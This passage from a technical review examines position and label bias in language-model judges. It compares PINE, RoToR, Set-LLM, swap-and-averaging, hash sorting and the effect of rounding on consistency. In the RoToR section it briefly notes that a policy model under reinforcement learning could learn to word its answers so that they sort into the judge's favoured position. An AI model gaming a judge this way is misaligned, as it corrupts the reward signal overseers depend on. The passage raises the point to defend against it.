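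| Llama-3-70B | 97.4 → 96.9 | 58.3 → 57.4 | 69.6 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 87.6 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 49.7 → 30.0 | 50.9 → 59.9 | 52.0 → 61.4 | 48.4 → 60.1 | 50.3 → 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58.9 → 73.0 | 48.7 → 45.2 | 50.9 → 53.7 | 54.1 → 61.0 | 53.1 → 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 77.5 → 85.8 | 44.2 → 38.7 | 62.6 → 58.6 | 59.3 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 61.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.7 → 93.0 | 51.2 → 49.8 | 80.5 → 79.7 | 66.8 → 76.7 | 72.8 → 74.8 |
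| Qwen1.5-72B | 94.0 → 93.9 | 51.4 → 46.1 | 77.8 → 78.2 | 68.2 → 69.0 | 72.8 → 71.8 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 96.2 → 95.5 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 81.1 → 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.6 → 96.6 | 68.0 → 67.1 | 83.3 → 83.0 | 85.5 → 91.3 | 83.4 → 84.5 |

The average rose for eight of the nine judges. For the larger judges, nearly all of the gain came from reasoning pairs. Position bias was also strongest on those pairs. Swapping the answers changed Llama-3-8B's verdict on 27.6% of reasoning pairs, compared with 10.3% of chat pairs.

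Accuracy on Chat Hard, which is mostly pairs designed to mislead a judge, fell for eight of the nine. Wang and colleagues read the errors behind the losses on Chat Hard and Safety and found that the judges followed instructions slightly less well. Some answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or gave the verdict in the wrong format. On safety prompts, the judges put too much weight on helpfulness.

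Removing position bias can expose a worse problem, as it did with the smallest judge, Qwen1.5-1.8B. One chat dataset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. With the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-1.8B chose correctly on 47.5% of these pairs, about the same as guessing. With PINE, it chose correctly on only 17.0%, far below guessing.

### Testing the gain on reasoning pairs

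Wang and colleagues emphasize a gain of 8 to 10 points on reasoning pairs over a random-order baseline, but that baseline looks too low. Llama-3-8B scored 80.3% when the correct answer was always first and 66.0% when it was always second, but its score in random order was 65.3%, lower than either.

Showing the answers in random order should give a score close to the mean of the two fixed orders, here 73.2%. Only pairs whose verdict flips with the order can move the score away from that mean, and Llama-3-8B flips on about 395 of the 1,431 reasoning pairs. Chance would therefore rarely shift the score by more than 1.4 points. PINE's 73.4% is 0.2 points above the mean, so it shows no clear gain over random order.

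The paper's appendix and the benchmark's scoring rules suggest an explanation. The reasoning category contains 447 math pairs and 984 programming pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the math pairs extra weight so that math and programming each make up half of the score. Wang and colleagues' appendix lists accuracy on each dataset for random order and for PINE. Weighting math accuracy and average programming accuracy equally reproduces the published reasoning scores of all nine judges to within 0.1 points.

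The fixed-order scores seem to weight every pair equally instead, so the next table recalculates the random-order and PINE results that way. The fixed-order column gives accuracy with the correct answer first, then with it second.

| Judge | Fixed orders | Mean of the two | Random order, published → recounted | PINE, published → recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3, 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 → 69.4 | 73.4 → 77.3 |
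| Llama-3-70B | 87.8, 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 → 83.5 | 87.6 → 90.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3, 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 → 49.6 | 60.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8, 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 → 52.5 | 61.0 → 57.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1, 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 63.0 → 65.7 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3, 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 → 73.6 | 76.7 → 82.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0, 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 → 75.5 | 69.0 → 76.9 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0, 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 → 81.1 | 86.2 → 88.8 |
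| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7, 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 → 89.7 | 91.3 → 93.7 |

For five judges, the recounted random-order score is within 0.7 points of the mean, which supports the explanation. The recount closes only part of the gap for Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, and it doesn't narrow the gap for Qwen1.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B is the exception, because its fixed-order scores fit the published weighting better. Wang and colleagues added this model separately and may have scored it with the official script.

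If this is right, PINE's published scores shouldn't be compared with the fixed-order scores for the other eight judges. On the recounted scale, PINE beats the mean of the fixed orders by 4 to 7.5 points for seven of them and by 1 point for Qwen1.5-72B. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gain is 6.4 points on the published figures. PINE therefore does improve most judges' scores, but usually by less than 8 to 10 points. Over all four categories, both Llama judges gain about 0.8 points on the same recount.

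Consistency alone wouldn't raise accuracy above the mean. If PINE kept every verdict that was already the same in both orders, then with PINE Llama-3-8B must have correctly judged about 65% of the reasoning pairs where its verdict had changed with the order, and Llama-3-70B about 90%.

The programming results are the most convincing. Each pair compares correct code with a buggy version, so the judge can't rely much on style. PINE raised average accuracy on these pairs from 76.2% to 83.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 85.0% to 93.2% for Qwen1.5-32B and from 86.4% to 93.2% for Qwen1.5-110B. Attending in both directions may help because it lets the judge check each version directly against the other.

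The math pairs are weaker evidence. They compare a human reference solution with a wrong solution written by a model, so style may reveal which is correct. With PINE, Qwen1.5-1.8B improved from 45.5% to 70.2% on these pairs, but its accuracy on programming pairs stayed at about 50%. It still couldn't tell working code from buggy code, so it probably hadn't become good at checking math either.

The math weighting also affects PINE's best-known result. With PINE, Llama-3-70B rose from 22nd to 7th place in reasoning among the generative models on the September 2024 RewardBench leaderboard. It scored 87.6%, just ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview (86.9%) and GPT-4o (86.6%). The scores appear to use the same weighting, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the other models ran without any correction for order. Most of Llama's gain came from the math pairs, where its accuracy rose from 66.4%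 to 80.5%.

### PINE against masked designs

Wang and colleagues also ran two of the judges with the candidates hidden from each other. The table gives accuracy on reasoning pairs, then on the full benchmark, using the published weighting.

| Design | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, random order | 65.3, 64.8 | 59.3, 60.9 |
| Candidates hidden, usual positions | 55.9, 61.9 | 51.4, 56.8 |
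| Parallel Context Windows (hidden, shared positions) | 56.5, 61.7 | 53.4, 55.2 |
| Same, with less attention from later tokens to the candidates | 55.4, 60.8 | 52.4, 55.4 |
| PINE | 73.4, 66.7 | 63.0, 61.5 |

All three masked designs did worse than the ordinary judge, and the gap was larger on reasoning pairs than on the benchmark as a whole. This fits earlier evidence that hiding candidates can harm a judge that wasn't trained with the mask.

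With Llama-3-8B as the judge, Parallel Context Windows scores 46.8% on Chat Hard and PINE scores 41.5%. Both scores are below 50%, so the judge picks the misleading answer more often than not. The higher score could therefore come from comparing the answers less well and guessing more, since guessing moves the score toward 50%.

The new mask seems to matter more for accuracy than the new positions. On the document questions, Wang and colleagues tested a version of PINE that kept the usual positions for the text being read. It scored about 0.3 points lower than full PINE on average, and 1.5 points lower with 20 documents. They suggest that this version, which avoids the sorting, may be enough for a developer who wants to reduce order dependence rather than eliminate it.

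### RoToR's single order

Yoon and colleagues object that PINE's positions are too unlike those in training, so the network never learned to process them. An ordinary model gives each token one position number and uses it everywhere. Under PINE, the same answer may be nearest in one head and farthest in the next, and may move again when the judge writes another word. PINE must also compute extra attention scores to choose the positions, and those scores can tie.

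RoToR replaces the importance scores with one global order, which it uses in every layer and head. The order can follow any rule that doesn't depend on the candidates' order in the prompt. The simplest rule sorts the candidates like dictionary entries, comparing token IDs instead of letters. Two candidates then tie only if their texts are identical.

Each candidate must still come last in the order its own tokens use, so RoToR treats the global order as a circle. Suppose five candidates have the global order A, B, C, D, E. For C's tokens, the order starts just after C and goes around the circle, giving D, E, A, B, C. For B's tokens, it is C, D, E, A, B. Tokens after the candidates all use the order A, B, C, D, E.

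With two answers, RoToR and PINE differ only in how they handle the tokens after the answers. Both methods order the answers as b then a when processing a's tokens, and as a then b when processing b's, so they give the answers' own tokens the same positions. For the tokens after the answers, PINE may change the order from head to head, while RoToR keeps the same order in every head.

The next table gives Yoon and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages. In the document tasks, one document contains the answer, and the scores are averages over that document's possible positions. The knowledge-graph task uses 30 short facts in shuffled order. MMLU questions have four options, and the scores are averages over 23 reorderings of them.

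| Task | Ordinary model | Set-Based Prompting | PINE | RoToR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 10 documents | 52.6 | 42.5 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| Questions about 30 documents | 52.8 | 14.1 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Questions about 30 facts | 49.5 | – | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| MMLU | 65.5 | 31.6 | 63.6 | 62.8 |

RoToR's advantage over PINE grows with the number of documents, as expected from the objection. RoToR also had slightly lower perplexity (6.65 against 6.91). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so the lower score suggests that RoToR's input is more like the training data. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE.

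RoToR's advantage did not hold for Qwen1.5-4B with 30 documents, where it averaged 44.7%, below both PINE (46.4%) and the ordinary model (47.0%). Taking the global order from a separate model that ranks documents by relevance raised its average to about 50.6%, but such a ranking also adds information about which documents matter.

With RoToR and 20 documents, Llama's score still ranged from 59.6% to 61.4% depending on where the relevant document was, even though no two documents tied. Rounding may explain the variation.

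### Routing between two versions of a model

On MMLU, both PINE and RoToR did worse than the ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues attribute this partly to options such as "None of the above", which make sense only in a particular position. Their remedy, Selective Routing, runs both the ordinary model and the invariant one on each question and compares their confidence. It adds 0.2 to the ordinary model's highest probability, then uses the answer from the model with the higher score. If the ordinary model gives its answer a probability of 0.55 and the invariant model gives a different answer 0.70, Selective Routing uses the ordinary model's answer, because its adjusted score is 0.75.

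With routing, Llama's average accuracy on MMLU was 65.7%, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary model. But routing used RoToR's answer on only about 7% of questions, so most of the order dependence returned. Reversing the options lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 65.1%, nearly the same drop as for the ordinary model (68.3% to 64.8%).

This remedy is of little use for a pairwise judge, because neither answer refers to its own place in the list and a tie option can go in the instructions. Routing also runs two models per pair, which removes the main reason for not judging both orders.

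### RoToR as a judge

Yoon and colleagues cite AI judges as a motivation, but they don't test one. Their results provide little evidence about pairs of answers, because RoToR's main advantages come from long lists. With two answers, RoToR assigns most of the same positions as PINE, ties are less frequent, and RoToR avoids less sorting. Even with four options, on MMLU, RoToR was only 10% faster than PINE.

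A fixed order also carries a risk that matters more for judges. RoToR ties the judge's tendency to favor the nearer or farther answer to the sorting rule instead of removing it. If the rule always puts answers that begin with "The" after answers that begin with "A", and the judge favors the nearer text, then an answer that begins with "The" has an advantage over every answer that begins with "A". The flip rate would be zero, so judging both orders wouldn't reveal the problem.

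In reinforcement learning, a model could learn to open its answers with whatever word sorts them into the better position. A developer could make this harder by sorting on a hash, a scrambled code computed from each answer's full text, which is unrelated to quality and hard to predict. Any advantage from position would then be random, so training would have no consistent pattern to exploit.

A much simpler baseline would be to sort the two answers before building the prompt and then run an ordinary judge once. Both input orders would produce the same prompt, so the verdict couldn't change, and the method would work with any model. The judge would still have its full position bias, but the sorting rule would determine which answer benefits. RoToR should do better, because its answers can attend to each other in both directions, but Yoon and colleagues don't compare it with this baseline.

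### Access to the model

Both methods change the model's attention step, so a developer needs the model's weights and the code that runs it. Wang and colleagues' software replaces the standard Llama program with a modified one, and the developer has to pass the prompt in parts, marking which ones are candidates. RoToR also requires a prompt made up of opening text, then the candidates, then closing text, which suits most judging prompts.

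The modified attention also rules out common ways of running models quickly. Wang and colleagues' code can't process several prompts at once, and it doesn't work with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, or FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention. Their judge took about twice as long as an ordinary one, though they made no special effort to optimize it. They recommend PINE only for capable models on tasks where position bias is a known problem.

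As with the masked designs, users of closed models can't apply either method, because no prompt can change the mask or the position numbers. The provider could offer an order-invariant mode, but without one, users can only change which prompts they send and how they combine the verdicts.

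## Labels, written reasoning and rounding as remaining sources of bias

The proofs for hidden candidates and for PINE compare two prompts that contain the same candidates in different orders. They assume that everything attached to an answer moves with it, including its label. An answer labeled "Response A" must keep that label after the swap. The proofs don't cover two answers exchanging labels, so a judge biased toward the label "A" can still change its verdict in that case.

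### Changing the place, the label or both

Developers usually swap two answers by exchanging the texts and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The first answer is still labelled "A", so each text changes both its position and its label. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four possible prompts for a pair.

Suppose a judge prefers answer a by 0.4 in log-odds, and adds 1.0 for whichever answer comes first and 0.5 for whichever is labeled "A". An order-invariant judge has the same preference and label bias but adds nothing for coming first. The table gives each judge's log-odds for a.

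| What changes for each answer | Prompt | Ordinary judge | Order-invariant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a as "A", then b as "B" | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Its place | b as "B", then a as "A" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Its label | a as "B", then b as "A" | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Both | b as "A", then a as "B" | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The order-invariant judge gives the same result in the first two rows, as the proofs guarantee. But the usual swap, shown in the last row, still changes its verdict.

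Swap-and-average handles this case better. Averaging the first and last rows gives 0.4 for either judge and removes both biases, as long as their effects are additive. Averaging the first two rows leaves the label bias in place, so a developer who judges both orders should keep the labels in their positions and swap only the answers.

The two biases can also cancel out in the usual test. If the ordinary judge added 1.0 for first place and 1.0 for the label "B", it would give 0.4 both before and after the usual swap. The flip rate would be zero, but moving an answer together with its label would change the verdict.

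Numbered labels can make an order-invariant model sensitive to order again. Yoon and colleagues tested RoToR on questions about 30 documents, moving the relevant document to different positions. Llama-3.1-8B's score ranged from 56.2% to 64.6% when the documents were numbered by position, but only from 59.0% to 59.5% without numbers. Egressy and Stühmer removed the option numbers from one of their datasets to avoid this problem.

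### Separate tests of the PA-GRPO judge

Zheng and colleagues ran the separate swaps on their Llama-3.1-8B judge, which they had trained with PA-GRPO. That training rewarded agreement under the usual swap, which changes place and label together. Each cell gives consistency, then accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Labels only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 79.0, 56.3 | 45.5, 55.0 | 58.3, 57.1 |
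| PreferenceBench | 62.8, 74.9 | 66.9, 74.2 | 87.2, 86.2 |
| MT-Bench | 92.2, 76.7 | 85.1, 77.4 | 88.0, 77.6 |
| RewardBench | 87.5, 70.7 | 82.0, 71.6 | 82.7, 71.0 |

On JudgeBench, the judge's remaining bias comes mostly from the position of the answers. Its score of 79.0% on the label test doesn't show that it judged 79% of pairs by their content, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% on that test and 0% on the order test.

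On PreferenceBench, the judge is consistent on 87.2% of pairs under the swap it was trained on, but on less than 67% when only the answers' labels or only their positions change. Its accuracy also falls by more than 11 points in these two tests, which both include a prompt with "B" before "A", an order the usual swap never produces. If the judge is about 86% accurate on the standard prompt, its accuracy must be only 62–64% when "B" comes first.

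There are two plausible explanations. The judge may have learned place and label biases that cancel out under the usual swap, as in the example above. Or it may have learned to use "A" to mean "the first answer", so that it names the wrong text when the first answer is labelled "B". These figures don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether training caused the problem, because Zheng and colleagues ran the separate tests only on the trained judge.

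In either case, the judge learned to be consistent under the swaps in its training data, but this didn't fully carry over to other swaps. A developer could train on all four prompts, which would double the number of prompts per pair. When CalibraEval fits its correction, it runs each calibration pair in only three of the four prompts, and it penalizes disagreement both when only the place changes and when place and label change together.

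Whether label bias or position bias is larger seems to depend on the task. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concludes that labels are the main cause of bias on multiple-choice questions, while the effect of position is less regular and varies by model and task. The JudgeBench result suggests the opposite, so both biases are worth testing for.

### Naming the winner without an ordered label

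The judge has to identify the winner, and one way is to repeat the winning answer's text. Egressy and Stühmer's models do this, which works well when the answer is a few words long. Repeating a 200-token answer would take 200 output tokens instead of one.

A program can instead compute the probability that the judge assigns to each answer's text as the verdict, without generating that text. But longer texts are less probable. If each token has a probability of one half, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −6.9 and a 200-token answer has −139. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, but the score can still favor a predictably worded answer over a better one.

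Removing labels reduces bias on multiple-choice questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this research, reports how much a model's success at finding the correct option varies with that option's label. Removing labels lowered this measure from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. It also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA.

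Another option is to keep labels but choose ones without an obvious order or meaning, since meaningful labels can have a large effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five judges two summaries written by the same language model, one labeled as coming from a language model and the other from traditional machine learning. Compared with unlabeled summaries, the labels moved 29–51% of the judges' probability toward the summary the label favored.

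Neutral symbols can also introduce bias. *Option Symbol Matters*, by Yang, Jian and Li, reports that changing only the symbols, for instance from A/B/C/D to i/ii/iii/iv, can change accuracy by about 10%. Developers can assign the labels at random for each pair, which takes no extra computation and stops the bias from favoring one system across a whole benchmark. Individual verdicts would still be affected, because the order-invariant judge in the first table would pick a or b depending on which was labeled "A".

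Averaging over both label assignments fixes that verdict but takes two runs, as many as judging both orders. In some designs, the second run can take less computation. In Set-Based Prompting, an answer's tokens can't attend to later tokens or to the other answer. If the label comes at the end of each answer, the program can store the computation for the answers and redo only the labels and the verdict. This wouldn't work for PINE or Set-LLM, where the label can affect the answer's own tokens.

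Scoring each answer in its own prompt removes the need to name the answers, but the scores tend to bunch. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign ads either a 1 or an 8. They reduced the bunching by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, the average is 7.9. If the probabilities for the other answer are 0.7 and 0.3, its average is 7.7, although the judge would most likely print 8 for both. With this weighting, separate scores did at least as well as pairwise comparisons. It helps less with large models, which tend to put nearly all the probability on one score.

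### Order invariance by sorting on a hash

Sorting the answers before building the prompt, as described in the previous section, makes any judge order-invariant but does not make it less biased. For example, a program can always put the answer whose text has the smaller hash first, which takes almost no time.

In the running example without label bias, the answer with the smaller hash always wins because the place bonus outweighs the preference. The flip rate is zero, but expected accuracy is the same as with a random order.

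In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs. Hash sorting would have made every verdict on those pairs repeatable, but the winner would have been whichever summary the hash placed second.

A developer can still detect the bias. The hash is unrelated to answer quality, so over many pairs an unbiased judge should pick the first answer about half the time. The developer can also add a secret key to the text before hashing, then repeat the run with a different key. This reverses the order of about half the pairs and shows how many verdicts change.

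How the answers are hashed also matters when a judge compares many of them. If each answer is hashed separately and the smaller hash goes first, the answer with the smallest hash comes first in every comparison. Among eight equally good answers, a bonus of 1.0 for coming first would give that answer an expected 5.1 wins out of 7, and the answer with the largest hash 1.9. A better method is to hash the two texts together, in alphabetical order, and use one bit of the result to decide which goes first. Each answer then comes first about half the time.

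RoToR's sorting rule carries a milder version of the same risk. A test by Yoon and colleagues shows that the order it produces affects the answers. With 30 documents, Llama-3.1-8B's average score was 59.2% under the original rule, 57.8% when they reversed it and 60.8% when they sorted by relevance. Scores on individual questions may have changed more, since gains and losses cancel in the average.

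PINE's internal order of the answers depends on attention, which is at least related to content. Designs that hide the answers from each other and give them the same positions have no internal order.

### The order in which a judge discusses the answers

When a judge reasons in writing, it has to discuss one answer before the other. If everything else is order-invariant, this doesn't make the verdict depend on input order, because the judge writes the same text either way. But which answer it discusses first can depend on the labels.

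Zheng and colleagues print four examples of reasoning from judges trained with ordinary GRPO and with PA-GRPO, all about one pair of answers to the question of why a healthy man might go to the hospital every day. All four examples discuss "Answer A" first, whichever text has that label. After the answers were swapped, the GRPO judge wrote that B might be more detailed, then chose A for its structure. The PA-GRPO judge chose the same text in both orders, but it gave eight reasons for that text when it was labelled A and seven when it was labelled B.

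Written reasoning can also strengthen the effect of labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a chain-of-thought prompt increased this effect for every judge, to 71% for Mistral. Judges may still benefit from reasoning, which greatly reduced flips for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench. A developer could have the judge write notes on each answer separately and compare them afterward, but the comparison would still need names and an order.

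### Random sampling

An order-invariant judge gives the same probabilities in both orders, but two verdicts sampled from those probabilities can differ. If the judge picks answer a 70% of the time, two verdicts will differ 42% of the time, by the 2p(1−p) formula from the first section. A test that samples one verdict per order would count these differences as flips.

The noise varies greatly between questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was zero on three of the 12 questions tested, but 28%, 44% and 46% on the three coding questions.

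A developer can avoid this by reading the verdict's probability directly or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Using the same random seed for both orders also works in principle, because identical probabilities and random numbers give identical text, but the verdict can still depend on which seed was chosen.

### Rounding

The invariance proofs assume that the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result rounds back down.

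Swapping two answers can change the order in which every attention layer adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded results. When two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, these small differences can change which one the model picks, and everything written afterward may then differ. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "have" and "know" were 46.65% and 46.64%.

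They measured the effect by changing the hardware and the number of prompts processed together, with greedy decoding throughout. On a set of competition math problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes much less reasoning, the standard deviations were 1.92 points and zero. The results suggest that judges that write long reasoning are the most exposed to rounding effects, although these weren't judging tasks.

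Egressy and Stühmer ran into this problem with Set-LLM. They trained it in bfloat16 but had to evaluate it in 32-bit arithmetic to get the invariance they had proved. In 32-bit, they saw no inconsistencies. They report almost the same evaluation time for Set-LLM as for the ordinary model, 365 seconds against 358, but they ran both in 32-bit. A developer who normally runs a judge in 16-bit would need extra compute for the higher precision and twice the memory to store the weights.

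Yuan and colleagues avoid the extra storage with LayerCast, which keeps the weights in 16-bit and converts them to 32-bit for each calculation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix with less overhead for a related problem, differences between runs at different precisions. The fix adds less than 4% to response time for small batches, but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. 32-bit arithmetic doesn't guarantee them either, because it still rounds, though much more finely.

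If a program sorts the answers and their labels by hash before passing them to an order-invariant model, both input orders lead to exactly the same calculation, even in bfloat16. The sorting removes rounding differences caused by order and settles PINE's ties, while the architecture limits the place bonus. The developer still has to keep the hardware and batch size fixed, because those can change the rounding even when the prompt is identical.

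## Accuracy and compute compared with judging both orders

Swap-and-average has a flip rate of zero by construction, apart from random sampling and rounding, so no other method can be more consistent. To improve on it, another method must be equally accurate with less compute or more accurate with the same compute.

The fairest single figure for this comparison is accuracy averaged over the two orders, with half credit for ties. Accuracy in one fixed order is a poor basis because the choice of order could decide whether a new method looks better or worse. In tests by Xu and colleagues, RRM-7B's accuracy on one benchmark differed by 46 points between the two orders. Consistent accuracy is also misleading, because it gives no credit for pairs where the verdict changes with the order, although a developer who averages both orders still gets a winner on those pairs.

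### What the second order adds

If a judge returns only verdicts, judging both orders doesn't raise average accuracy, because when the two verdicts disagree, exactly one is right. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders can raise it, because the average favors the verdict the judge was more confident about.

Liusie and colleagues measured this gain in the study that introduced their distilled students. Four models compared news summaries on coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance, and the table gives accuracy averaged over the four qualities. The middle column shows a one-pass alternative that rescales the judge's probabilities so that each position has the same average probability across the dataset.

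| Model | One order | One order, rescaled | Both orders, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 69.3 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| FlanT5-11B | 62.6 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 60.8 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 64.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 |

Averaging raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and quality, by a mean of 3.9 points. Rescaling gave about half of that gain with a single pass, but it lowered accuracy in four of the 16 cases. The models tested are old and have strong position biases, so newer judges may gain less from either method.

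The choice of judge mattered as much as judging in both orders. FlanT5-3B judging in one order was as accurate as FlanT5-11B judging in both, and used roughly a seventh of the compute.

Rescaling suits judges that answer with a single label. Wang and colleagues tried a related calibration method on judges that write an explanation first, and it produced unusable text. They attribute this to the method's assumption that all tokens should be equally likely.

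### J1's judges with half credit for ties

When flips and ties get half credit, J1's separate scorers lose most of their lead over the pairwise judge at 8B and fall behind it at 70B. The next table shows these figures, calculated from the results of Whitehouse and colleagues, and includes the untrained Llama judges. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy across the two orders for pairwise judges, and consistent accuracy plus half the tie rate for separate scorers.

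| Judge | PPE Correctness: consistent, average | JudgeBench: consistent, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise | 30.2, 54.4 | 32.3, 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 42.9, 55.5 | 46.3, 59.8 |
| J1-8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9, 58.3 | 45.4, 58.5 |
| J1-8B, separate scores | 53.8, 58.5 | 57.7, 61.7 |
| J1-70B, pairwise, both-order data | 61.2, 72.6 | 60.0, 70.8 |
| J1-70B, separate scores | 65.0, 71.9 | 60.0, 68.3 |

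The 8B separate scorer's remaining lead on JudgeBench is 11 of the 350 pairs, which could be due to chance. Llama already led by about five points with separate scores before any judge training, so J1's training doesn't explain the lead.

Taking more samples changes the ranking again. On PPE Correctness, a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judges from 59.2% to 61.9% at 8B (for the version trained on both orders with the ordinary reward) and from 72.9% to 73.7% at 70B. Averaging 32 scores per answer brought the separate scorers to 60.7% at 8B and 74.8% at 70B. This moves the 70B scorer from slightly behind the pairwise judge to slightly ahead. However, the scorer's five subset scores average 77.8%, not the reported 74.8%, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

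The separate scorers also used more compute, with 64 calls per pair compared with the pairwise judge's 32. The pairwise judge saw each pair in a single random order, so all 32 of its votes had the same position effect. Splitting the votes evenly between the two orders would use about the same compute and cancel much of that effect.

### PINE and Set-LLM against both orders

Of the order-invariant methods, PINE has been compared most directly with averaging over both orders on a judging task. PINE allows attention between the candidates and ignores their input order. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on two judges.

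| Judge and test | Averaging over orders | PINE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning pairs | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, all of RewardBench | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, reasoning pairs | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, all of RewardBench | 61.3 | 61.5 |

The full score is the mean of four categories, so the results outside reasoning can be calculated from these figures. On the other three categories, averaging was ahead by about 0.3 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, so PINE's whole advantage comes from reasoning pairs.

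As noted earlier, it is unclear how Wang and colleagues weighted the reasoning pairs, and this affects the comparison with averaging too. If the averaging results use the same weighting as PINE's, PINE leads by 4.4 and 4.8 points. If they weight every pair equally, as the fixed-order scores seem to, PINE's lead grows to about 8 points once its scores are recalculated the same way. PINE scores higher in both cases, but the result comes from only two judges, both now old.

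Parallel Context Windows, which hides the candidates from each other without retraining the judge, did much worse than averaging the judgments from both orders. On reasoning pairs, it trailed by 12.5 points for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen.

When a model is trained with the candidates hidden from each other, its accuracy compares much better with that of judging every order. Egressy and Stühmer compared Set-LLM with ordinary models that had equivalent training and took a majority vote over all orders of the options. Set-LLM was more accurate in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On PIQA, the dataset with two options per question, it led for all five models, by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

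However, the PIQA vote was a weak baseline. With two options there are only two votes, and Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, so voting had no expected advantage over a single run. It changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for every model. Averaging the probabilities would have been a stronger baseline.

On ARC-Challenge, most questions have four options, so the vote combines 24 runs. Voting raised the ordinary models' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.8 points and beat Set-LLM for three of the five base models. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how Set-LLM would compare with averaging on long answers.

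### Consistency without agreement with people

A judge can have a low flip rate and still judge poorly. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators of machine translation on data that include pairs of Chinese translations of the same English sentence. The FiRE method asks a language model which translation is more faithful, which is more fluent and which better preserves the style, then combines the three verdicts. MT-Ranker is a family of models trained to pick the better translation directly.

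The table covers pairs of translations where human annotators preferred one. Agreement is the share of these pairs where the evaluator chose the same translation.

| Evaluator | Consistency | Agreement, original order | Agreement, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Ranker-Base | 79.1% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| MT-Ranker-XXL | 62.7% | 60.7% | 41.9% |
| FiRE with DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
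| FiRE with QwQ-32B | 76.5% | 65.3% | 64.6% |

MT-Ranker-Base is the most consistent evaluator, but it agrees with people less often than FiRE does. If it always picks a winner, the identity from the first section implies that it chose the wrong translation in both orders on about 35% of pairs, compared with about 23% for FiRE with DeepSeek-R1.

(For MT-Ranker's original order, the swap test lists 54.7% and 61.6%, which are its results on Russian sentences. The table uses the English results that Gao and colleagues give elsewhere. The swapped figures may contain the same mistake, but MT-Ranker-Base trails FiRE on both languages.)

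FiRE also shows that judging the second order adds little when a judge returns only verdicts. Gao and colleagues reconciled the two orders on each of the three criteria and then combined the results, which takes six calls per pair instead of three. Agreement was 65.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 64.6% with QwQ-32B, both within half a percentage point of the average over single orders.

Combining the criteria first and then keeping only the overall verdicts that matched across orders lowered agreement to 54.1% and 53.8%. The identity predicts 53.9% and 53.2%, because this version of the tie rule gives no credit for flipped pairs.

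### The cost of one comparison

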